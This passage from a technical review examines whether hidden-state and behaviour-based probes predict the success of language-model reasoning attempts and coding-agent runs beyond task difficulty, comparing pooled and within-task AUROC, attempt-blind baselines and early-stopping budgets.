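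Standard temporal-difference learning avoids this by treating the later prediction as a fixed target and updating only the earlier one. The true value function is then a stable solution, but it still includes the task's success rate, because V(s_0) is part of every later value. A probe trained this way can learn to update its estimate during an attempt, but the estimate still reflects the task's difficulty.

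The main evaluation uses only the estimate of V(s_0), which is how Zhu and colleagues measure difficulty. The value probe's AUROC averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the question and 0.62 for question length alone. On the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than the value probe on both benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.71 in mathematics and 0.65 against 0.63 on science questions.

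Xu and colleagues also read the value at the last token of the response, where the AUROC was mostly above 0.8. But they sampled one response per question, so the AUROC still compares responses to different questions.

To test whether the probe tracks how an attempt is going, a researcher could sample several attempts at each task and compare V̂(s_t) between successes and failures after the same number of tokens. Subtracting V̂(s_0) wouldn't change this comparison, because it is the same for every attempt at a task. The difference V̂(s_t) − V̂(s_0) is more useful when there is only one attempt per task, because it is zero whenever the prediction stays constant throughout an attempt. But the probe may detect that a task is hard more clearly after some reasoning than from the prompt alone. The difference would then decrease on hard tasks even if the attempt was going no worse than usual, so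 same-task comparisons remain the stronger test.

A second probe in the same study comes closer to this. Xu and colleagues call it a dopamine probe, after neurons that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They estimate the value at each paragraph by sampling continuations, and train the probe to predict the change in value from one paragraph to the next. Because the label is a difference, the task's success rate cancels out. They also standardise each coordinate of the activations over the response's tokens, which removes any constant the task adds. This standardisation uses the whole response, so a live monitor would need a different method.

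Some information about difficulty can still help the probe. Its training and test data include only changes of more than 0.3, so a value above 0.7 can only fall and a value below 0.3 can only rise. A probe that detected the current value could predict the direction of many changes without using information about the latest paragraph. Even on these selected paragraphs, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model.

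Using this probe to guide a search gives stronger evidence. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates from the same prefix and the probe chose one, so task difficulty could not affect the choice. On competition mathematics, the probe's choices led to an average accuracy of 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. Xu and colleagues used the best layer for the probe, which may have raised its result somewhat. The gain over random choice still suggests that the probe can distinguish better from worse continuations of the same attempt.

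## Baselines when each task was attempted only once

Centring, pairwise training and within-task AUROC all require several attempts at the same task. Many datasets contain only one attempt per task, because agent runs are expensive or because the researchers sampled one answer to each question. A researcher then cannot hold difficulty fixed by comparing a success and a failure on the same task. As Bulut points out, the only remaining option is to test whether the hidden states improve on an attempt-blind baseline, which predicts the outcome from information available before the attempt begins.

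### Measuring the gain

The test compares the AUROC of the baseline with that of a combined model, which has the baseline's inputs plus the hidden states:

ΔA = A(baseline + hidden states) − A(baseline).

The procedure is:

1. Assign whole tasks to folds, and use the same folds for both models.
2. Fit the baseline on the training folds, choosing its settings by inner cross-validation.
3. On the same training folds, standardise and compress the hidden states, add the baseline's inputs, and fit the combined model.
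4. Score the held-out tasks with both models. Compute ΔA once every task has two out-of-fold scores.
5. Resample whole tasks, as for a within-task AUROC, keeping both scores for each drawn task. Recompute ΔA each time to get its 95% interval.

A sample with many clear-cut tasks raises both AUROCs, so their difference usually varies less than either of them.

Step 3 compresses only the hidden states, for a reason Kirin explains in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Earlier versions of that study applied PCA to the hidden states and the baseline's inputs together, although there were 24,576 hidden coordinates and only a handful of baseline inputs. In one dataset the baseline inputs kept about 0.01% of the weight, and the combined probe scored the same as the hidden states alone. The measured gain was then the difference between the hidden states' score and the baseline's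 score, which can be zero or negative even when the hidden states contain new information.

### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

A positive ΔA can come from information about the attempt or from information about difficulty that the baseline lacks. Suppose the hidden states measure difficulty exactly, with an AUROC of 0.85, but contain no information about the attempt. If the baseline is prompt length, a rough indicator of difficulty with an AUROC of 0.65, adding the hidden states gives a gain of 0.20. The gain falls to 0.10 with text features that reach 0.75, and to 0.01 with a difficulty estimate that reaches 0.84.

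Kirin's first set of 599 logic questions shows how large this effect can be. His baseline was the model's confidence in the first 48 tokens of its answer, which had an AUROC of 0.515. The hidden states reached 0.758, an apparent gain of 0.243. He then added prompt length and the number of proof steps, which reached 0.686 by themselves. The gain fell to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162. He had also corrected the PCA by then, so the two gains are not exactly comparable.

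A strong baseline has a drawback too, because the same information about the attempt then adds less to the AUROC. If the baseline's score and the attempt signal are both normally distributed, with equal spread among successes and failures, and are independent given the outcome, the best combination of the two has an AUROC of

Φ(√(a² + b²)), with a = Φ⁻¹(A_baseline) and b = Φ⁻¹(A_attempt).

| Baseline | Gain from an attempt signal with AUROC 0.60 | Gain from an attempt signal with AUROC 0.75 |
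|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A probe may be picking up substantial information about the attempt itself when it beats a strong baseline by only 0.04, and none when it beats prompt length by 0.20.

### Baselines from weakest to strongest

| Baseline | Difficulty it can miss |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | almost everything except the size of the problem |
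| Text features, such as word frequencies or embeddings | the strengths and weaknesses of the model |
| Human difficulty ratings | differences between what people and models find hard |
| Probe on the model's own hidden state at the end of the prompt | difficulty that becomes readable only once the model starts reasoning |
| Another model's hidden states for the same prompt | abilities peculiar to the model under study |
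| Success rate of other models, or of the same model's other attempts | differences between models, and sampling noise in the rate |

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared several of these baselines on about 4,000 competition mathematics problems. They estimated each model's success rate on each problem by sampling answers, then tried to predict that rate from the prompt. Across five model settings, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated success rates was 0.19 to 0.30 for prompt length, 0.25 to 0.47 for word frequencies and 0.40 to 0.64 for a linear probe on the last prompt tokens.

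The order does not always hold. When a small Qwen model gave one greedy answer per maths problem, prompt length predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. A baseline's score also depends on how it is built. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got about 0.60 from issue text and repository names. They cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that, on a different set of software-repair tasks, reached 0.786 from the problem statement alone and 0.841 with further properties of the task. Combining all the available baselines is therefore safer than picking the highest-ranked one.

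If a model attempted each task only once, its own success rate on each task is unavailable, but other models may have attempted the same tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two open coding models whose per-task success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across 500 shared tasks, so either model's success rates would be a strong baseline for the other.

### Probes that read only the prompt

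A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt is itself attempt-blind, because the model has not yet started its answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, fitted such probes to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each probe used the difference between the mean hidden states for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. The baseline was a classifier trained on the same outcomes, but its input was embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model.

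| Test questions | Probe AUROC, six models | Text-embedding AUROC, six models |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

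On new trivia questions, the text baseline beat the probe for five of the six models, so a score of 0.8 on them is no evidence that the model's internal state contains anything the question's text lacks. The probe transferred better to the other factual questions and to simple sums, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as evidence of a signal about the model's own competence. But the two predictors differed in their classifiers as well as their inputs. The baseline's classifier, which has 3,072 inputs, may pick up more quirks of trivia questions than the probe, which uses a difference between two averages. Transfer also doesn't measure what the hidden states add to the embeddings, which would require fitting both together.

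On GSM8K, neither predictor did much better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning have different correctness signals. A baseline should be trained on the same kind of task as the probe, because a difficulty estimate trained on trivia would leave almost all of GSM8K's difficulty in the probe's apparent gain.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kinds of problem, and got AUROCs above 0.7 in most mathematics settings. They conclude that models encode a model-specific difficulty that differs from human difficulty. They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. At every effort level, the probe was better than difficulty ratings derived from students' results at predicting whether the majority of five answers would be correct. From low to high effort, the correlation between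 the probe's predictions and these human ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

Success also became harder to predict with more reasoning. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlation for word frequencies fell as well, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the probe's drop need not mean that the hidden states contain less information about difficulty. The success rates probably had less variation to predict, because the model was more accurate and each problem had only five sampled answers.

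### Hidden states from another model

A probe that beats human ratings may still be detecting what is hard for language models in general, rather than for one particular model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's correctness from other models' hidden states. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and an embedding model of similar size. Each model read the same question, and a linear probe on its hidden state at the last token predicted whether the target model would answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the target model's own hidden states minus that of the best probe on another model's, averaged over layers.

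| Questions | Full test sets | Only questions where one model was right and the other wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, three datasets | −0.012 to +0.021 | +0.015 to +0.034 |
| Mathematics, two datasets | −0.025 to 0.000 | −0.060 to +0.012 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's own states had an advantage, and only on factual questions. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness, so they may just represent questions better.

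Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models can hide a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed can predict Llama's success fairly well without access to Llama. To remove this effect, they trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where the two models' results differed. Probes on the target model's own states then had a small, statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but no such advantage in mathematics.

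This selection puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. During training, signs that Gemma will succeed help predict Llama's success, but in the selected questions Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds. The outside probe could therefore do worse even if Llama's states contained nothing special about Llama. The selection would also make the outside probes lose more accuracy than the target's own, which is the result Ashuach and colleagues cite against a related objection, that the selected questions are simply harder. The embedding model provides better evidence because it answers no questions and so has no successes to mislead its probe. The probe on the target's own states outperformed the embedding model's probe on the factual questions too.

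Another model's hidden states are a demanding baseline. In mathematics, they predict a model's correctness about as well as its own hidden states do, and on factual questions the difference is a few hundredths at most. All these probes use hidden states from before the answer begins, so even a clear advantage for a model's own states would only be about which questions that model can answer.

### Incremental tests during the attempt

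Three studies have measured what information from the attempt adds to a baseline that includes difficulty.

| Test | Baseline | Baseline plus attempt | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, maths, first 512 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 | +0.026 | −0.054 to +0.167 |
| Kirin, second logic set, first 48 tokens | 0.681 | 0.734 | +0.053 | −0.006 to +0.109 |
| Same, with the end-of-prompt state in the baseline | 0.709 | 0.758 | +0.049 | +0.008 to +0.089 |
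| Kirin, school arithmetic, first 96 tokens | 0.620 | 0.678 | +0.059 | −0.039 to +0.156 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, whole agent runs | 0.894 | 0.923 | +0.029 | not given |

Bulut recorded one long run by each of two small models on each of 89 maths problems, and fixed the whole analysis before evaluating the 17 test problems once. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five simple measures of the problem text and the identity of the model. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the average uncertainty of the next-token predictions and how far the hidden state moved between tokens. These did not include the hidden states themselves, so the study did not test a linear probe on activations.

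Only 33 test runs qualified, and the results were unstable. Leaving out the difficulty level raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 and turned the gain of 0.026 over the baseline into a loss of 0.035. For one of the two models, the baseline already ranked all 16 runs perfectly, which left no room for improvement. Bulut also tried four other cut-off points after the planned test and found no detectable gain at any of them.

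For his second logic set, Kirin decided in advance to control for difficulty. The baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. Nobody would know the correct option for a new question, but the hidden states already contained it after 48 tokens, so leaving it out of the baseline would have given the hidden states an unfair advantage. The baseline and the hidden states scored 0.681 and 0.683 separately and 0.734 together, which suggests that they contain partly different information.

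Under Kirin's plan, this gain counted as unresolved, and small details of the procedure could change whether its interval included zero. For example, how the software broke ties affected which questions went into which fold. Over 31 random ways of breaking ties, the gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but the interval excluded zero in only 16. Adding the end-of-prompt state to the baseline barely changed the gain and gave an interval just above zero. The early reasoning therefore probably contains information that neither the question features nor the prompt state captures, though this could still be difficulty that becomes readable only as the model works on the problem.

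Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could use a much stronger baseline because their 17-model collection has about three runs per model–task pair. They compared three predictors on 6,727 runs. M0 used only the failure rate of the pair's other runs, M1 used only observable features of the current run, and M2 used both. Their pooled AUROCs were 0.894, 0.726 and 0.923, respectively. M1 beat chance by 0.226, but the same features added only 0.029 to M0. Adding them also left the average squared error of the predicted probabilities at 0.103.

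Even the 0.029 gain may come mostly from task difficulty. The features of the current run had a within-task AUROC of only 0.587, and by the formula above, a signal of that strength would add less than 0.01 to M0. M0 estimates each failure rate from about two other runs, so the current run's features can improve that estimate just by indicating how hard the task is. The formula is only a rough guide here, because M0 takes few distinct values and its scores are far from normally distributed.

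### Why an interval that includes zero does not show there is no effect

When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no gain, but also with the other values in the interval, although values near its ends fit less well than those near the estimate. Bulut's interval extends to +0.167, which would raise the baseline of 0.83 to an almost perfect ranking. By the same formula, an attempt signal with a within-task AUROC of 0.75 would raise 0.83 to only about 0.88, a gain well inside the interval. Bulut therefore reports that no gain was detected, and treats this result as weaker evidence than the study's within-problem analysis.

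To show that a gain is negligible, a researcher has to decide beforehand on the largest gain that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it. This can take a lot of data. Bulut's interval is 0.22 wide with 17 test problems. If the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, narrowing it to 0.02 would take about 2,000 problems.

On Kirin's second logic set, the planned test of what the hidden states add to the baseline could not exclude zero. But in the same-question comparison, the same probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of held-out pairs, so it would be misleading to read the unresolved gain as no effect.

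## What confidence and value probes still detect when the task is held fixed

Repeated attempts at the same task allow a more direct test than adding hidden states to a baseline. A researcher can train one probe and score it twice, once over attempts at mixed tasks and once over attempts at the same task. In studies that do this, a probe that reads early in an attempt usually has a pooled AUROC of 0.6 to 0.85 and a within-task AUROC close to 0.5. Probes that read later do better, especially just before the model states its answer.

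### The first tokens of a maths solution

David's probe had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, but he had only one attempt per problem, so problem difficulty could explain the whole result. Bulut reconstructed the experiment with a public collection of solutions written by the distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model, 256 for each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The collection contains only text, so Bulut ran the recorded tokens through a compressed copy of the model to obtain hidden states. The copy's most probable next token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time on average, so the states are probably close to the originals but not identical.

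The probe read the last four tokens written so far, and Bulut kept all solutions to each problem in the same fold. With eight solutions per problem, the pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849 (95% interval 0.735 to 0.919). Bulut then scored the same probe on all 256 solutions to the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. These problems contain 94% of the collection's failures. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527).

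The ordinary probe might have learned the wrong direction, so Bulut later trained a centred probe and tested it on new problems, and also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. All the within-problem averages in the table weight problems by their number of failures.

| Tokens read | Pooled, ordinary probe | Within problem, ordinary probe | Within problem, centred probe | Within problem, separate probes |
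|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.476 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.481 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.519 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 | 0.507 |

For the ordinary probe, the interval for within-problem AUROC includes 0.5 at all ten positions that Bulut tested. Pooled AUROC falls quickly, and its interval also includes 0.5 from 16 tokens onwards. No solution ends before 128 tokens, so solutions ending early can't explain this fall. Bulut attributes it to the newest tokens' states, which reflect the prompt at first but lose that information as the model writes. The states at the end of the prompt don't change, so a probe that reads them could still predict difficulty later.

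The centred probe scores 0.556 after 32 tokens, with an interval of 0.522 to 0.588, but this is the highest of ten values. When Bulut shuffled the outcomes within problems, the average ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, so 0.556 is just above the range of chance results and the later values are within it. However, six of the ten intervals are entirely above 0.5. A weak signal that transfers between problems is therefore likely, though all ten tests use the same solutions, so they are not independent confirmations.

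The separate probes found a much stronger signal in three problems, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 after four tokens. These problems have only 18, 49 and 17 failures among their 256 solutions. The first two are the problems whose failed solutions are much shorter because they skip most of the reasoning. The centred probe scored 0.93 and 0.86 on these two without training on them, which suggests that skipping the reasoning looks similar across problems.

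On the third problem, the centred probe scored only 0.33, so whatever separates that problem's solutions does not transfer. Length doesn't explain the separation, which Bulut attributes to an early difference in content. But when outcomes were shuffled, the best of 22 problems still reached 0.76, so 0.78 may also be partly luck.

The three problems contain 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they hardly affect a failure-weighted average. If the probe were exactly at chance on the other 19 problems, its average would be 0.513 with failure weighting and 0.547 with equal weighting. A probe can therefore average near 0.5 and still be useful on a few problems. The problems with the most failures, 216 and 223 out of 256, showed no such signal.

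Bulut's ten positions cover only the start of the reasoning, since about 94% of the solutions continue past 512 tokens. The data come from one small model and one subject. They show that a pooled AUROC of 0.85 after four tokens can reflect almost entirely difficulty, but they don't show what a probe could detect halfway through a solution.

### Four models and three benchmarks

He and colleagues made the same comparison more widely before training PAIR, their probe for ranking attempts at the same question. They applied an ordinary linear probe about 15% of the way through each attempt. They tested it on new questions, first comparing attempts across questions and then comparing only correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, with equal weight for each question that had both.

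| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K), across / within | Competition maths (MATH), across / within | Logic (BBH), across / within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.51 |
| Distilled R1, Llama 8B | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| Average | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.52 |

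The AUROC falls by at least 0.13 in eleven of the twelve cases, which is too consistent to be due to chance. He and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the test sets contain about 150 questions for mathematics and 75 for logic, so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little.

The distilled R1 model on school arithmetic is the exception, with an AUROC of 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them. Another ordinary probe, which read a quarter of the way through the attempt, reached 0.60 within questions for the same model and benchmark, so the result is probably not a fluke. He et al. don't explain it. One possibility is that the position of the 15% mark reveals the attempt's final length, which a comparison after a fixed number of tokens would rule out.

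He and colleagues also checked whether the model could already answer the question when a probe predicted success. For two of the models on school arithmetic, they cut off each attempt, added "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. Early in the attempt, almost none of the completions were correct, but a small neural network could already predict the final outcome well from the hidden states. The network's AUROC first fell and then rose as the answer approached. He and colleagues suggest that it fell because the question's influence faded, which agrees with Bulut's explanation.

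On an easy question, the model may be very likely to succeed if it can keep reasoning, yet unable to answer immediately. The value of a prefix can therefore be high even when a forced answer from it is wrong. The low accuracy of the forced answers shows that the early probe was not detecting an answer the model had already worked out, but the probe's estimate of the chance of success could still be accurate.

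### Coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fitted linear probes to the two open coding models in their study, testing 16 combinations of layer and turn for each. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the average within-task AUROC was 0.509, and one combination, at 0.551, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For Laguna-XS.2, the average was 0.513 and no combination was significant. A within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher is therefore unlikely for Laguna-XS.2, but a weaker signal, such as 0.53, is still possible.

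The three-input length baseline was almost at chance within tasks, but it beat the best Laguna-XS.2 probe on pooled AUROC by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Token position probably includes the prompt, so the baseline may have measured the length of the task description as well as that of the agent's messages.

The probe did worse than this baseline, which also suggests that it may not have been trained well. The hidden states predict run length almost perfectly, so a well-fitted probe should have been able to use length at least as well as the baseline did. With 2,048 coordinates and far fewer tasks, the training may have missed useful information. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked that their pipeline could recover a feature containing the outcome, and it reached an AUROC of 1.000. But such a strong signal is easy to find, so the check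 is only weak evidence that the probe would find a faint one. They also trained the probes on ordinary outcome labels, so a probe trained on centred hidden states might do somewhat better.

Monitors that use only the agent's visible behaviour show the same gap between pooled and within-task AUROC. EarlyEval, a released system by Shi and colleagues that stops unpromising runs, has a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the Qwen3-Coder runs before the agent has done anything. Its within-task AUROC at that point is exactly 0.500, as it is for any predictor that gives every attempt at a task the same score. After one step, the within-task AUROC is 0.49 to 0.52, depending on the version. Even at the end of the run it stays below 0.58, while the pooled AUROC reaches 0.77.

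### Studies that report stronger signals

Other studies report much better prediction, but they probe the model at different points and use different controls. According to Bulut, neither *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang and colleagues) nor the study by Yuan and colleagues compares its probes with a question-only baseline.

| Study | What the probe scores | Control for difficulty | Comparison with the task fixed |
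|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | intermediate answers | none | none |
| Yuan and colleagues, early probe | first step of a solution | none | none |
| Yuan and colleagues, late probe | finished solutions | same-problem comparison | correct against incorrect solutions |
| *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* | completed reasoning | text features and rated difficulty | steps of the same failed attempt |

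Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs above 0.9 come from states where the model has just written an answer, so the probe is judging an existing answer rather than forecasting how an attempt will end. Results after four or 512 tokens therefore don't contradict theirs. Comparing right and wrong answers within one attempt would require matching them by position, because a model often keeps the right answer once it reaches it, which makes later answers more likely to be right.

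Other evidence suggests that part of this signal would remain in within-problem tests. In He and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary probe that read just before the final answer had an average within-question AUROC of 0.72. Miglani and colleagues' probes also distinguished working programs from slightly altered, failing ones. But neither result comes close to 0.9 on average, so it is plausible that the intermediate-answer results would shrink under such tests, as Bulut predicts.

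Yuan and colleagues' same-problem check also found a much weaker signal than their pooled AUROC suggests, and it covered only finished solutions.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* applies more controls than either. It covers two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 144,000 attempts by each at 35,854 hard maths problems. Its confidence probe is a small transformer, not a linear probe, and can combine the hidden states of all the reasoning steps. At the final step, the probe has a pooled AUROC of 0.81 on new problems for both models. A classifier that uses eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reaches 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The probe's lead is statistically clear but smaller than the AUROC margin of 0.05 set in advance.

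Regressing out length, rated difficulty, problem source and answer form lowers the probe's AUROC to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one. These controls remove only the difficulty that the ratings capture, so the remaining AUROC can still partly reflect difficulty that the ratings miss.

To test which failures the probe detects, the study also samples 8 or 16 continuations from points throughout each failed attempt and records how many succeed. Some attempts never had a real chance of success (a rate above 10%), some lost it partway through, and some kept it until the end. At the final step, the probe for the larger model wrongly put the chance of success at 50% or higher for 80% of the attempts that never had a real chance, 81% of those that lost it, and only 47% of those that kept it.

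The probe may therefore be better at detecting hesitation than error, since a model that has settled on a wrong answer can look much like one that has settled on the right one. Even after adjusting for length, rated difficulty, answer position and the highest success rate the attempt reached, the probe misses attempts that became hopeless partway through more often than attempts that remained open. The gap is 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller one. But a second probe, trained partly on the success rates of continuations, showed the opposite pattern using the same hidden states, so which failures a probe misses more often depends on how it was trained as well as on what the states contain.

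Comparing steps within one failed attempt holds the task fixed completely. For the larger model, the confidence probe's estimate was lower at the step where the attempt became hopeless than at other steps in a similar position. This is direct evidence that a confidence probe can track how an attempt is going. The study found no such difference for the smaller model, for which it had only about a tenth as many attempts to compare.

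Finding that step is harder. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find it came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the attempt. The rule beat the probe in all ten training runs. Averaging five probes slightly outperformed the rule, but only under one of two ways of weighting the training data. The labels limit any such test because they come from a few continuations at about every second step.

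The same study trained a value probe on the success rates of continuations from failed attempts that initially had some chance of success. Its average error was larger than that of always predicting zero. This is a poor result, but the measure favours predicting zero. Suppose 60% of prefixes have a true success rate of 0, the rest have a rate of 0.5, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. Correctly predicting the mean rate of 0.2 for every prefix gives an average absolute error of 0.24, while always predicting zero gives 0.20. Squared error, or a comparison of values within attempts, would better test whether the probe tracks value.

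Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Ruan and colleagues in which hidden-state probes predict failure from an agent's first round of interaction. Stopping the runs that were predicted to fail saved many tokens in a text-based crafting game and a simulated shop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that these early predictions may reflect task difficulty, but their own experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't confirm this. They also cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a system by Wang and colleagues that is trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs at the same task. It raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, so its success is compatible with a weak early signal.

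### Why some attempts are easier to tell apart

Later states generally contain more information about how an attempt is going. In the SWE-agent collection, within-task AUROC rose over the first ten turns even when the set of runs was held fixed. In the runs used for the hidden-state probes, features of the agent's behaviour performed close to chance at the early checkpoints and reached 0.656 only when computed over whole runs. The ordinary probes in He et al. did best just before the answer.

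More text does not always help. On Qwen3-Coder-480B's runs, a behaviour-based predictor stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth. Using the same features for both collections changed the SWE-agent results by at most 0.035, so the choice of features doesn't explain why the two collections differ.

The acting model may explain part of the difference. Across the 17 models in one collection, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models (rank correlation −0.66). It was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The SWE-agent runs show the same trend after ten turns, with an AUROC of 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. Weak models may fail in more obvious ways, for example by repeating an action that doesn't work.

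The scores for individual models are noisy because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model if split evenly. With three attempts per task, the standard deviation from chance alone would be about 0.075, so the strongest models' scores are compatible with 0.5, while the weakest model's 0.832 is clearly above it. The models also have different mixed tasks, because a strong model always solves many tasks on which a weak one has mixed results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore treat the relationship as an association, not as an effect of capability.

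Some late signals come from an answer already in the text. They can help to choose among finished attempts, as PAIR does, but they arrive too late to save many tokens. On completed maths solutions, the confidence probe and the text classifier differ by only 0.03 to 0.04, which also suggests that much of the late signal is visible in the writing.

Probes can detect distinctive failures much earlier. The skipped reasoning on two of Bulut's problems and the early wrong conclusions in Kirin's pairs of logic answers are both cases of a model answering too soon, which may be one of the easier failures to foresee. The early probes found nothing comparable on hard problems where most attempts fail after long and apparently normal reasoning.

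### Choosing tasks and stopping attempts

A signal about difficulty can still save computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded agent runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy chooses a task and draws one of its recorded runs at random. That run's tokens count against the budget, and if the run succeeded, the task leaves the pool. The score is the number of different tasks solved before the budget runs out.

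The main policy starts from another model's results. If the other model solved a task s times in n attempts, the policy represents the unknown success rate by a beta distribution with parameters

α = 1 + s, β = 1 + n − s.

Nine successes in ten attempts give an average of 10/12 = 0.83, and one success in ten gives 2/12 = 0.17. The policy draws a success rate for each remaining task from that task's distribution, divides it by the task's average resource use, and runs the task with the highest ratio. This method, Thompson sampling, mostly chooses tasks that seem easy and use few resources, but sometimes tries tasks whose success rates are uncertain.

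With a budget of 2 million tokens for the Qwen3.6 agent, this policy solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn. A policy given the agent's own success rates solved 173. A fixed ranking based on the other model's success rate and each task's token use solved 167, so learning during the run was not necessary here.

These figures probably overstate what difficulty alone can do. All the policies except taking tasks in turn were also given each task's average token use, calculated from the agent's complete recorded runs. A developer facing new tasks would have to estimate both token use and difficulty. The other model was also an unusually good predictor of difficulty, because nearly the same tasks are hard for both models. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, starting with success rates from Llama models led to 46.1 tasks solved, compared with 52.5 when starting with no information.

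Stopping runs early was much less successful than choosing which tasks to run. For Laguna-XS.2, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used Automata, the behaviour-based monitor they had reconstructed, to decide after five turns whether to continue a run. They tuned its threshold on half of the tasks and tested it on the other 250. Early stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than task choice alone, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. Combining the two solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than task choice alone, but every interval included zero.

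They then simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC. Stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens and about 0.84 with 10 million. If the monitor made most of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did at 25 million.

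A simple calculation shows why the requirement is so high. Suppose a monitor reads a run after a fraction f of its tokens. Finishing the run costs the remaining fraction, 1 − f, while a new attempt at the same task costs the full amount. Starting again gives more successes per token only if

V(s_t) < (1 − f)·V(s_0).

A restart a quarter of the way through is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success has fallen by more than a quarter. The next table gives the increase in successes per token from following this rule at that point, assuming that successful and failed runs use the same number of tokens and that the monitor's scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

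| Within-task AUROC | Gain if the task's success rate is 0.5 | Gain if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 3% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 almost never justifies a restart. Even a good monitor gains little on easy tasks, and a good policy chooses those tasks first. With a larger budget, the policy has to move on to harder tasks, which would explain why the required AUROC falls as the budget grows.

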